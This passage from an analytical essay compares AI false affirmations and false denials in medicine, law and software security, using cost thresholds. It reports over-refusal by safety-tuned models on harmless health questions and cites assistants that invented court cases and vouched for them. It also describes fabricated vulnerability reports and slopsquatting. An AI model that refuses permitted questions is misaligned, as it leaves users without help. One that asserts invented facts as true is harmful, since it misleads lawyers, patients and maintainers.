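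That paper went online on 6 May 2024, so the replies from April must have come from the earlier material. A model trained before the hoax could have picked up the word only by searching the web, which suggests that at least some of the chatbots were repeating search results. The systems relied on real documents that contained the word, which is a different failure from inventing a disease from memory.

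The question affected how readily the chatbots affirmed the disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only the symptoms, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned screens and blue light. Users who asked about bixonimania by name had already supplied the false assumption that it existed.

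The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Its discussion section called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease look more credible to language models. After November 2024, even an assistant that searched only peer-reviewed articles could have found support for it. The journal retracted the article in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* the following month.

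Believing in bixonimania may do little harm directly, since it will probably lead only to less screen time or tinted glasses. The greater danger is that a person overlooks the real cause of their symptoms. Among the 250 patients in the journal article, 26 had anaemia and 22 had a thyroid disorder, both of which can darken the skin around the eyes. Someone who blames bixonimania may never have a blood test for either, so falsely affirming one disease can implicitly deny another.

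### Thresholds for a drug question

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a new painkiller is safe with their other medicines. Abstaining costs one unit (c), the effort of calling a pharmacist. A false warning costs 5 (A), because the person may use a less effective painkiller for a few days. A missed interaction costs 100 (D), because it could put them in hospital. With these illustrative figures, the deny threshold is 1% and the affirm threshold is 80%.

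The next table gives the chance that action is needed after each answer from DeepSeek-Chat and ChatGPT-5, using their results in the oral-surgery study.

| Model's answer | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-Chat: no action** | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| **ChatGPT-5: no action** | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| **ChatGPT-5: action required** | 20% | 2.2% |

At a base rate of 10%, the probability of an interaction when ChatGPT-5 answers "no action" is below the deny threshold, so an assistant could pass the answer on as a "no". When DeepSeek-Chat answers "no action", the probability is well above that threshold, which justifies only an abstention. The probability when ChatGPT-5 gives an alert also falls between the two thresholds, so the assistant should present the alert as a possible interaction to check.

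The table omits DeepSeek-Chat's alerts because the model made only nine correct ones, too few to judge. It raised no false alarms in 450 cases, but its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 0.8%. With that rate and a base rate of 1%, an alert might have only an 18% chance of being right.

Treating ChatGPT-5's alerts as abstentions would cost much less than acting on them. Over the 500 cases, acting directly on DeepSeek-Chat's answers would cost 4,100 units and acting on ChatGPT-5's would cost 1,075. Calling a pharmacist about every patient would cost 500. Calling only about the 244 cases that ChatGPT-5 flagged, and accepting its "no" for the rest, would cost 344, including the one miss. This assumes that the pharmacist is always right, and it depends on ChatGPT-5's high recall. If its true recall were 89%, its "no action" answers would carry a 2% risk of being wrong, which is too high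 for a denial.

An abstention helps only if it leads the user to check. "I'm not sure, please consult a professional" gives the user little reason to do anything. A more useful reply would be, "The Liverpool checker lists no clear data for this pair, which doesn't mean the combination is safe. Ask your pharmacist before your first dose of the new medicine, and keep taking your HIV medicine in the meantime." This reply names the source, states what it shows, and gives the user something specific to do.

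If an abstention is worded so vaguely that one user in five takes it to mean "no", abstaining about a real interaction costs about 21 units instead of 1, and the threshold for affirming falls from 80% to about 16%. An alert from ChatGPT-5 has a 20% chance of being right, so the assistant would do better to warn the user outright than to abstain this vaguely.

Abstaining also costs more when help is hard to reach. With these error costs, it stops being worthwhile when its own cost reaches about 4.8 units. Someone in severe pain at night and far from a pharmacy may need the assistant's best answer, which would be a warning if the chance of an interaction is above 4.8%.

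Refusing to discuss a medical question is worse than either kind of abstention because the user doesn't learn what is uncertain. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, which covers 31,920 harmless health questions that resemble harmful ones, found that safety-optimised models often refused up to 80% of the hardest ones. A developer may count those refusals as safe, but a user with an urgent question still has to decide what to do.

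### When a false warning is worse

Inventing a drug interaction can do more harm than missing one. Someone with a mechanical heart valve usually has to take a blood thinner for life, because a clot on the valve can cause a stroke. Suppose this person asks an assistant whether the blood thinner interacts with a new eye drop. They may stop taking the blood thinner if the assistant invents a dangerous interaction, but may only get a few more bruises if it misses a real but mild one.

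If the costs are swapped, so that A is 100, D is 5 and c is still 1, the assistant should say no when it puts the chance of an interaction below 20% and yes only when it puts it above 99%. At 15%, it should say no, whereas in the painkiller example it should abstain. DeepSeek-Chat would also become the better choice of model. With the error counts from the oral-surgery study, its 41 misses would cost 205 units, while ChatGPT-5's 195 false alarms and one miss would cost 19,505.

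The harm from a false warning depends on which medicine the user stops taking. If the assistant adds "don't stop your blood thinner, and leave out the eye drop until you have spoken to your doctor", a user who gets a false warning goes a few days without eye drops instead of risking a stroke. The affirm threshold can then come down again. An assistant that knows only the names of the two drugs can't tell which one the user would stop, so it should ask, or include an instruction to keep taking the drug in every warning about one that is dangerous to stop suddenly.

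Sometimes both errors do serious harm. A missed interaction could make a patient's cancer drug much less effective, and an invented one could lead the patient to go without it. If either mistake is 100 times as bad as the trouble of calling the oncology pharmacist, the assistant should say no when the probability of an interaction is below 1%, say yes when it is above 99%, and refer the patient to the pharmacist in between.

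## Law: invented cases and missed precedents

### From an answer to a courtroom

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, judges decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions, or precedents. A higher court's ruling generally binds the courts below it, while a ruling from another state or country may persuade them but doesn't bind them. A lawyer might ask an AI assistant, "Has any court in this state refused to enforce a clause like this one?" The answer can affect whether the client sues, what settlement the client accepts, and what the lawyer writes in a brief, the document that sets out one side's arguments.

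If the assistant invents a case and the lawyer cites it, the opponent pays lawyers to look for it and the judge may have to hold a hearing about it. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites New York judge Linda Kevins as saying that invented opinions can also harm the reputations of the judges they name as authors. The client can also suffer. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false AI citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Other clients still win because the rest of their argument is sound.

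If the assistant wrongly says that no court has ruled on a question, the lawyer may tell the client to drop a good claim, and no opponent or judge will see the mistake. Or the lawyer may make an argument that a binding decision has already rejected.

The best-known invented cases come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such rulings, records that the lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

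Opponents and judges don't catch every false citation, even though looking one up is easy. In May 2026, a California appeals court found that a trial judge had relied on a fictitious case. Volokh (2026), in *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*, notes that the opposing lawyer had promptly pointed out the error. Subtler misuse is easier to miss. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one motion where the lawyers had misquoted authorities, misstated them or taken them from the wrong jurisdiction. The opponent had flagged one false quotation in its reply.

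### The count of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

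The database counts court decisions rather than invented cases, and a single decision can cover many citations. A decision normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. The entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database in mid-October involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for.

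Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mainly to better models. Delay may also explain part of it, since a court can take months to rule on a filing and the ruling then takes time to reach the database.

Citation accuracy improved unevenly across earlier models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations was about 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of including at least one false citation if the errors were independent. The newer models also cited cases that were more obscure and therefore harder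 to verify. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so this result doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026.

Courts have since imposed much harsher penalties than the $5,000 fine in *Mata*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* quotes two orders from June 2026. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers whose briefs cited nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. The lawyers had claimed these were typing errors. The court wrote that a competent lawyer can't just confirm that the AI's cases are real and roughly on point and "call it a day". Five days later, a Mississippi judge, Sharion Aycock, removed all four lawyers from a case over their "practice of blindly relying on technology" and barred two of them from her district for two years.

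Judges have made the same mistake. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court cancelled an injunction against a state law on diversity programmes and moved the case to another judge, after the first judge's orders had cited a nonexistent case.

### Duties to find and disclose precedents

The American Bar Association's Model Rules for lawyers, which most US states have adapted, cover both errors. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law to a court, and requires them to disclose any authority from the controlling jurisdiction that they know to be directly adverse to their client, if the opponent hasn't already done so.

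The disclosure duty covers only adverse precedent the lawyer knows about, so a lawyer who believes an assistant's false claim that none exists isn't knowingly withholding it. The failure then falls under Rule 1.1, and the court has to rely on the opponent to find the case. That safeguard is weak if both sides use similar tools. *Perhaps Due to the Asynchronous Thelma and Louise, Neither Side Requests Sanctions* (Volokh, 2026) reproduces a California case from February 2026 in which both sides' briefs cited a nonexistent case. Two assistants could also overlook the same real case.

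A client who is harmed because a lawyer missed relevant law can sue for malpractice. In *Smith v. Lewis*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1975, a lawyer had told a woman in a divorce, without researching the question properly, that her husband's retirement benefits were not community property, the property that spouses share. A jury awarded her $100,000, and the court upheld the award. It held that lawyers must know the elementary principles of law and find the less familiar rules that standard research would readily uncover. They aren't liable for every wrong opinion on an unsettled question, but they must do enough research to form a reasonable one.

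The lawyer's advice that his client had no claim amounted to a false denial. A lawyer who gave the same advice today, relying on an AI assistant, would have a poor defence if an ordinary search of a legal database would have found the relevant decisions.

### Why missed cases seldom appear in any count

A brief that omits a precedent looks like any other brief. If the judge finds the missing case, the judge may apply it without saying that the lawyer should have found it or that an AI was involved. If nobody finds it, the court decides the dispute on incomplete law. If the client never sued, there is no ruling. To win a malpractice claim, the client must discover the omission and usually prove that the result would have been better without it.

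Charlotin's database would exclude missed precedents even when courts notice them, because an omission contains no invented material. Advice on checking AI's work has the same gap. Hicks lists fake citations, misstated cases, overturned cases and weak arguments, and explains how to catch each, but does not list precedents that the AI failed to mention. California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed a similar rule, but both proposals cover only what a lawyer cites.

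Suppose, with made-up figures, that AI assistants cause lawyers to cite 1,000 invented cases and overlook 5,000 real ones. If courts notice and write about 30% of the inventions and 1% of the omissions, 300 inventions and 50 omissions will appear in their rulings. Inventions would then seem six times as common as omissions, even though lawyers made five times as many omissions. We therefore can't tell from the sanctions record which error happens more often.

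Lawyers may fear citing an invented case more than missing a real one, because a fine for an invented case is public and falls on the lawyer, while the harm from a missed case falls mostly on a client who may never hear of it. Developers who sell to lawyers may also treat invented cases as the worse error. Judges still criticise omissions they notice. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Ninth Circuit dissent that lists the "ostrich-like tactic" of ignoring adverse precedent alongside citing cases that an AI invented.

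### Tests of research tools

Measuring missed cases requires questions with known answers. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models, including GPT-4, on questions about US federal cases. The simplest question gave a real case's name and citation and asked whether the case existed, so every wrong answer was a false denial, and a model that always said "yes" would have scored perfectly. Other questions tested for false affirmations by including a false premise, such as asking why a judge had dissented from a decision that the judge had joined.

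Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 questions to commercial legal research tools that search documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The study counted incomplete answers separately. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated about 17% of the time, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, compared with about 18% for Lexis+ AI.

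"Incomplete" meant that the tool declined to answer or gave an answer without a supporting source. This is closer to abstention than to a missed precedent, so the study doesn't show how often the tools overlooked a case. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) misdescribes the study's main result as fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses. That figure also covers wrong statements of law and real sources that didn't support the answer.

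Demir tested newer models on a task where both errors are visible. Each of 5,314 questions gave an excerpt from a court opinion that cited an earlier case, and asked which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the opinion cited that case for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. A sixth option was that none of the holdings was right.

| | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
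|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| **pplx-decider** | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| **Jev** | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev and pplx-decider are decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. To choose "none" is to claim that the right holding isn't on the list, so choosing it wrongly is a false denial, although Demir calls any choice of "none" an abstention. Jev made the fewest false affirmations and by far the most false denials. Gemini made almost as few false affirmations and far fewer false denials, which shows that a better model can reduce one error without a matching rise in the other.

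Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed and sending the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, the second check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review, which it surely is for a court filing. The reviewer would have to check more than 12.7% of questions, though, because Demir counted a review as needless only if the right holding was on the list.

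These questions concern what a case stands for, not whether it exists, and they gave the models a short list to choose from, which a lawyer looking for a precedent doesn't have. Tests of whole briefs come closer to real work. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A brief that relies on such a decision implicitly denies that it was set aside.

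### When a checker calls a real case fake

A tool built to catch invented cases can also make false denials. Liu and colleagues put errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs, such as impossible page references, mismatched names and altered quotations, and asked AI agents to find them. They used briefs from before 2022 to avoid citations that a chatbot had invented. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different agent system, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were right.

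Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 genuine citations for which CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, returned no result. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better partly because it ran other searches, which confirmed 40 of the citations. It left 33 undecided.

A real case can also look fake because someone mistyped its page number. Liu and colleagues' agent found more than ten such errors in the original briefs. When one federal court counted a lawyer's fabricated citations, it excluded real cases cited with a wrong page, volume or name. Spill's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces the order.

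These tests are better evidence than the court record, which has few documented examples of a real case wrongly called fake. Judges have a procedure that helps them avoid this mistake. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, had found no trace of a cited case on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, or in the court's electronic records. He withheld judgment, calling the case "seemingly nonexistent" and giving the lawyer ten days to explain. This check can fail, as it did in *Mata*, where the lawyers answered a similar demand with invented copies. A copy settles the matter only if it comes from the court that issued the decision or from a reliable database.

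### A citation going into a filing

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant whether a case cited in a draft brief is real. A false "yes" costs 50 (A), because it may lead to a fine and damage the client's case. A false "no" costs 20 (D), because the lawyer drops a real case that would have helped. Abstaining costs 1 (c), the effort of looking the case up. With these illustrative costs, the assistant should say yes if the probability that the case is real is above 98%, say no if it is below 5%, and abstain otherwise.

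In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about 93% of GPT-5.1's citations were sound, short of the 98% threshold. The best GPT-4o release reached 98.8% and would just have passed. But Liu and colleagues counted as errors only cases that didn't exist or had the wrong name, so a lawyer would still have needed to read the cases that even this model cited to check whether they supported the argument.

Suppose a lawyer looks up a citation from GPT-5.1 in a free database that lacks 5% of real cases and returns nothing for any false citation. If the search finds nothing, the citation still has about a 42% chance of being real, so the assistant should abstain and suggest another source. If a commercial database that lacks only 1% of real cases also finds nothing, and its gaps are unrelated to those of the first, the chance falls to about 0.7% and the lawyer can safely drop the citation.

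Telling a court that an opponent invented a case is more serious. If we set the harm of a false accusation at 200, the deny threshold falls to 0.5%, and the two empty searches are no longer enough to say the case doesn't exist. The lawyer should report that neither database has the case and ask the opponent for a copy. This also satisfies judges who expect lawyers to speak up. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeals court that asked why the other side hadn't pointed out the errors in a brief.

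### Early research

At the start of a case, A and D have very different values. An assistant may have a vague match for a decision that would win the case. Listing it when it doesn't exist wastes one look-up, so A is 1. Leaving it out when it does exist could lose the client a strong argument, so D might be 50. Abstaining also leads to one look-up, so it has no advantage over listing the decision as doubtful. That leaves a single threshold of A/(A + D), or about 2%, and the assistant should list any decision whose probability of existing is above it.

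This rule can produce very long lists. If an assistant lists 1,000 cases that each have a 2% chance of being real and useful, the lawyer can expect to find about 20 useful cases and look up about 980 for nothing. With these costs the list is barely worthwhile, and few lawyers would check every case. It helps to put the most probable cases first and to state where the list stops.

The assistant should be much slower to say that no court has ruled on a point. With D at 50 and c at 1, it should say so only if the chance that a ruling exists is below 2%. If rulings exist for 30% of such questions, an empty search justifies that answer only if the search would find an existing ruling more than about 95% of the time. Otherwise, the assistant should say only that it found no ruling and state which courts and dates it searched.

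A list made under the 2% rule becomes dangerous when someone copies it into a brief, where the same doubtful case needs a 98% chance of being real. Something similar happened in *Lacey v. State Farm* in 2025. Charlotin records that a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini to produce an outline, and that colleagues at two law firms put its citations into a brief without checking them. At least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyers removed some errors after a court-appointed official raised questions, but the revised brief still contained six errors. The firms had to pay $31,100, and their client lost the request for evidence that the brief supported. An assistant can reduce this risk by writing "not verified" beside each doubtful case, so that anyone who copies the citation also copies the warning.

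## Software security: missed vulnerabilities and false reports

### A flaw, a report and a name

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private files. Developers may ask AI assistants whether some code contains a vulnerability, whether a reported vulnerability is real, or whether a named thing exists, such as a public vulnerability record, a software package or a particular version of it. Wrong answers to these three questions harm different people.

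| Question | Who pays for a false denial | Who pays for a false affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| **Does this code contain a flaw?** | People who use the software, if an attacker finds the flaw | The developer who hunts for a flaw that isn't there |
| **Is this reported flaw real?** | The same users, and the person who reported it | The maintainers who investigate the report |
| **Does this record, package or version exist?** | A developer who overlooks a warning or an update | A developer who acts on an invented warning or installs an attacker's package |

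The person who asked may never learn that the assistant missed a vulnerability, just as they may never learn of a missed precedent. But attackers search the same code and can use the same AI tools, so one of them may find the vulnerability first.

### Error rates in AI code review

Researchers need code whose flaws they already know to measure both errors. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) asked six general-purpose models and their own specialised model to label each of 150 functions (short units of code) in C, Java and Python as vulnerable or harmless. The published rates imply that about 78 of the functions were vulnerable, a base rate of 52%.

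| | Recall | Specificity | Missed (of 78) | False alarms (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 92% | 57% | 6 | 31 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 90% | 54% | 8 | 33 |
| **Defense-LLM (specialised)** | 84% | 90% | 12 | 7 |

Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash each called 103 of the 150 functions vulnerable. Defense-LLM missed twice as many flaws as Sonnet but raised fewer than a quarter as many false alarms. On this set, Sonnet is the better choice if a missed flaw is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Dahiya and colleagues, who trained Defense-LLM, have an interest in the result. They trained it to answer "harmless" when unsure, so part of the difference comes from the models' different thresholds for reporting a flaw. A model also had to name the right type of flaw to get credit, so it may have detected some of the "missed" flaws but misclassified them.

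The same study tested models on five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities, without showing them the source code. The general-purpose models found only 4% to 8% of the vulnerabilities, or 10% to 19% when they could use professional testing tools. An empty result from such a test is therefore almost no evidence that an application is secure. If an application has a 30% chance of containing a particular flaw, and a model that detects 8% of flaws doesn't find it, the chance that the flaw is there is still 28%.

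Recall is much harder to measure on real projects, because nobody knows how many flaws they contain. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that a high share of AI detectors' warnings on real projects were false, and that conventional tools often gave many more warnings, most of them also false. The researchers had an AI system, Codex, judge 6,442 of the warnings and checked only a sample of its verdicts. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, rates systems by precision, the share of their findings that are correct, because people can check every finding but can't count the flaws a system misses.

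### How rare flaws fill a report with false alarms

Flaws are much rarer in ordinary code than in a test where half the functions have one. The table below is for a hypothetical project with 10,000 functions, 50 of them flawed (a base rate of 0.5%). The first two rows apply the error rates from the study, and the other two describe imaginary tools with far higher specificity.

| | Flaws found (of 50) | False alarms (of 9,950) | Share of alerts that are right |
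|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 46 | 4,288 | 1% |
| **Defense-LLM** | 42 | 965 | 4% |
| **90% recall, 99% specificity** | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| **90% recall, 99.9% specificity** | 45 | 10 | 82% |

With 199 clean functions for every flawed one, Sonnet's alerts would be right 1% of the time, compared with 70% in the test. The third tool wrongly flags only one clean function in a hundred, yet more than two-thirds of its alerts would be false. The better choice also switches from Sonnet to Defense-LLM, unless a missed flaw is more than 800 times as bad as a false alarm.

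These figures are for a model that reads each function once and gives a verdict. Newer systems can follow data through a whole program and test suspected vulnerabilities, and the best of them do much better. Anthropic reported that reviewers checked 1,752 findings in open-source code that its Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical, and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real. The reviewers agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4% of the 1,752.

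### Reports to curl

False affirmations do the most harm when they reach people who didn't ask for them. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations and a small team of maintainers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published detailed accounts of the security reports it receives. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes a security team of seven people, several of whom spend anywhere from hours to days assessing a single report.

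During 2025, the project received many long, confident reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one in which the function it named did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session offered as proof was made up. The share of reports that the team confirmed fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The team therefore had to assess more than 20 reports to find one vulnerability, up from six or seven.

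curl tried several remedies before giving up on its bug bounty, the payments it offered for valid reports. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public worked a little better, but not well enough. The bounty ended on 1 February 2026.

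The invented reports then almost disappeared. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) records that by April the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16%, even though nearly every report involved AI and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send bad reports, but better models became available at about the same time, so curl's figures can't show how much each change contributed.

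Better reports did not reduce the curl team's work. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day (Stenberg, *The pressure*, quoted in Willison, 2026). The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that it could rest. In October it published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release (Stenberg, weekly letter, 16 October 2026). Later that month, the project began asking people to file less serious vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders could help. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) calls the change part of a "survival strategy".

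The remaining false affirmations are mostly about whether a real defect counts as a vulnerability. In May, an analysis by Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After hours of work, the team accepted one, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorts them as follows:

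- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was the reverse of the truth. It asked the team to replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

These results are far below the 90.6% that Anthropic reported. curl has had years of audits, so it has fewer vulnerabilities left to find, and the team had recently become stricter about what counts as one. The scanner was right 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% of the time if any problem counts.

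Finding possible flaws now costs far less than checking them. In his slides, Stenberg quotes the company Contrast Security on a scan of a 1.8-million-line business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. Someone who runs such a scan on another project's code and forwards the results pays only for the scan and leaves the review to the project's maintainers.

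### Invented packages

Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and AI assistants often suggest which ones. In the largest early study of invented package names, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which repeated the measurement on newer models, reports that in the 2025 study, on average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The 16 models invented 205,474 different names.

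Trying to install an invented package normally causes only an error, but anyone can register an unused name. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that attackers can collect the names that popular models often invent and publish malicious packages under them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A programmer who follows the assistant's suggestion then installs the attacker's code.

If an AI assistant suggests a package that doesn't exist, a programmer who searches for the name will find nothing and discover the mistake, unless an attacker has already registered it. In that case the search finds a package, and the false affirmation appears to be true. A programmer therefore needs to know who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether the project's own documentation names it.

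*The Range Shrinks* found lower but still substantial rates in five models from 2026. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. All five invented the same 104 names. Asking a second assistant would not reliably expose one of these, and they would be obvious names for an attacker to register.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that supplying models with relevant information from a package registry reduced the share of Python packages that were invented from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models. Judging by the counts, the models mentioned invented packages about 65% less often and real ones 12% less often, though some of the omitted real packages may have been unnecessary.

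Researchers who count invented package names can make false denials themselves by counting real names as invented. Python's standard library comes with Python, so not all of its modules are in the package registry. Without a correction for this, the same study would have reported an invention rate of 32.3% instead of 24.7%. Early versions of *The Range Shrinks* had a similar problem because they checked names against package lists from 2025 and treated the names that programmers use to load real packages as package names.

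### Vulnerability records

Each publicly known vulnerability normally has a CVE identifier, which consists of "CVE", a year and a number. This format makes fake identifiers easy to invent and hard to spot by eye. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real identifiers and 100 invented ones. It wrote believable descriptions for 97 of the invented identifiers. For the real ones, 95 of its descriptions were unrelated to the actual vulnerability. When the researchers asked whether the invented identifiers were real or fake, ChatGPT flagged none of them as fake.

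ChatGPT had little room to abstain in the first task because the instructions required it to fill in a form and write nothing else. One person judged the answers. ChatGPT also had no access to a vulnerability database, which would have exposed most of the fakes.

A database can also omit real identifiers. *Never Emitted* (2026) checked 303 security advisories that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had reviewed and published. For six of them (about 2%), the official CVE service returned "not found". If the service lacks 2% of real identifiers, and half of the identifiers that users ask about are real, an identifier with no result still has about a 2% chance of being real. An assistant with a deny threshold of 1% should therefore check GitHub's advisories before denying that an identifier is real.

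### Flawed code that AI tools passed

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) describes giving OpenAI's o3 model a section of Linux code containing a vulnerability he already knew about. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs. In 66 runs it made a false denial, concluding that the code had no bug, and most of the other runs produced false reports. When given more code, it found the vulnerability in 1 of 100 runs, but it also found another that Heelan had not known about.

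Repeated runs help. If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, 28 runs have about a 90% chance of finding it at least once. They would also produce about eight false reports, and they would not find a flaw that the model can't recognise at all. o3 dates from 2025, and newer models are much better at this work.

AI scanners still miss vulnerabilities. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in curl and that OpenAI's scanner showed an empty list. AISLE, a company that sells AI code audits, then sent 29 reports, and within days curl's maintainers had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This account comes from Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026), which AISLE published and had every reason to publicise. But curl's maintainers decided which reports to accept, and Stenberg's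 *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year. The empty lists were abstentions rather than denials, but a busy developer could easily have taken them to mean that curl had no vulnerabilities left.

An assistant can also implicitly deny vulnerabilities by recommending software without mentioning its known ones. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that models specified at least one library version with a known vulnerability in 37% to 56% of programming tasks. In 72% to 91% of cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's knowledge cutoff. A developer who later notices the problem usually can't fix it with a minor update, because 95% of the vulnerable versions had no safe alternative in the same major series.

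Apart from the study of library versions, this evidence is anecdotal. It shows that AI tools approve flawed code, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. There is even less evidence about assistants denying that a real vulnerability record or a recent package version exists. Such denials probably happen, especially for versions released after a model's training, but a developer who notices one can correct it in a minute and has little reason to write about it.

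### What a reproduction shows

A single demonstration can settle a claim that code is vulnerable. Lbath and colleagues call this a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that triggers the flaw. If the program misbehaves as predicted, a maintainer no longer has to rely on the assistant's confidence.

The imaginary tool with 99% specificity raised 145 alerts, of which 45 were real flaws and 100 were false. If a developer tried to reproduce each one, and succeeded for 80% of the real flaws and, because of faulty tests, 1% of the false ones, that would leave 36 real flaws and one false alarm. About 97% of the alerts with a working reproduction would then be real flaws, compared with 31% of all alerts.

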